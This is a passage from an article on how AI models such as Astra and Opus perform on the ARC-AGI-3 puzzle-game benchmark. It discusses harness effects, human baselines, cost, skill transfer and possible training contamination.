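| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than on the Standard harness with maximum effort. Oddly, it also did better at "none" than at "low" on the Standard harness. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but it may be because a model with no private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which can remain in context for the next turn.

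The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the same harness, the gain was from 7.8 to 62.7 percent. For a comparison with people, though, the Provider Adapter seems fairer, since the human testers could remember why they had made their last move.

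The Provider Adapter manages memory in a general way, which is a different kind of help from a strategy for a particular game. Before the release, researchers studied three of the public games and wrote harnesses, which ARC Prize then tried on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. This result supports Togelius and colleagues' complaint about custom software, and the rigidity here was in code that people had written.

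### Learning during a game and transferring a skill

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. It kept notes in its own compact notation on object positions, the rules it had inferred and the moves it planned. In a separate test, where it could also write and run code, it built a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving patrols as it encountered them, and checked its predictions against the screen. But its best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they completed.

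"Almost certain failure" is therefore no longer true of small unfamiliar puzzle games. Success on these games may not carry over to the 100-game test that Togelius and colleagues proposed, because commercial games can be much longer, more varied and played in real time. ARC Prize itself says that its games are tightly bounded, with fixed rules and goals, and that Astra's result doesn't show human-level general intelligence.

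The evidence from commercial games is mostly anecdotal. Pleines and colleagues' agents never reached the third gym in Pokémon Red, whereas OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished the game's remake, Pokémon FireRed. But FireRed came out in 2004, so Sol had almost certainly been trained on text about it. A better example is a randomised challenge that Sol beat in Slay the Spire 2, which was released after Sol's training data ended. The game is a sequel, though, so the training data may still have covered much of how it works.

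These results make it unlikely that reinforcement learning by itself causes rigidity. A more plausible cause is narrow practice combined with having no way to revise the policy afterwards. If the opponent's paddle freezes in Pong, the Atari agent keeps following the same policy, however many balls it misses. A language model's weights are also fixed during play, but after a few misses the model could write down that the opponent's paddle no longer follows the ball and change its plan.

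Learning a new game is different from transferring a trained skill. HackAtari tests how much of a trained skill survives a change, while ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a player learns a game from the beginning. A model that is excellent at learning new games could still become rigid if a developer trained it on one game for millions of rounds and then swapped the functions of two keys. It might notice the swap, or it might carry on as Opus 4.7 did after its lucky first level.

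An early competition came a little closer to testing transfer. In the summer of 2025, entrants developed agents using three public ARC-AGI-3 games, and ARC Prize scored the agents on three hidden ones. The winner, StochasticGoose from Tufa Labs, used reinforcement learning and a small image-processing network to predict which actions would change the screen. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58 percent. Favouring actions that change the screen helps in almost any game of this type, much as a bonus for exploring does. But ARC Prize describes the approach as trying as many actions as possible in the hope of winning by chance, so the result doesn't show that the agent applied knowledge of one game's rules to another.

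Practice on similar tasks can also raise scores without making a model better at new ones. ARC Prize believes this happened with its earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the benchmark's code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. This suggests that such puzzles were common in its training data. Developers could likewise train models on large numbers of generated games that resemble ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize doesn't report whether OpenAI trained Astra on any such games. If it did, part of Astra's score reflects transfer from related games rather than learning from scratch.

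Researchers could measure transfer directly by training a pretrained model with reinforcement learning on one set of games, then testing it on other games with similar mechanics and on the original games with altered pictures or controls. They would also need to test the model before this training to find out whether the training helped or made it more rigid. ARC-AGI-3 is poorly suited to this because its designers deliberately left out games that share a solution.
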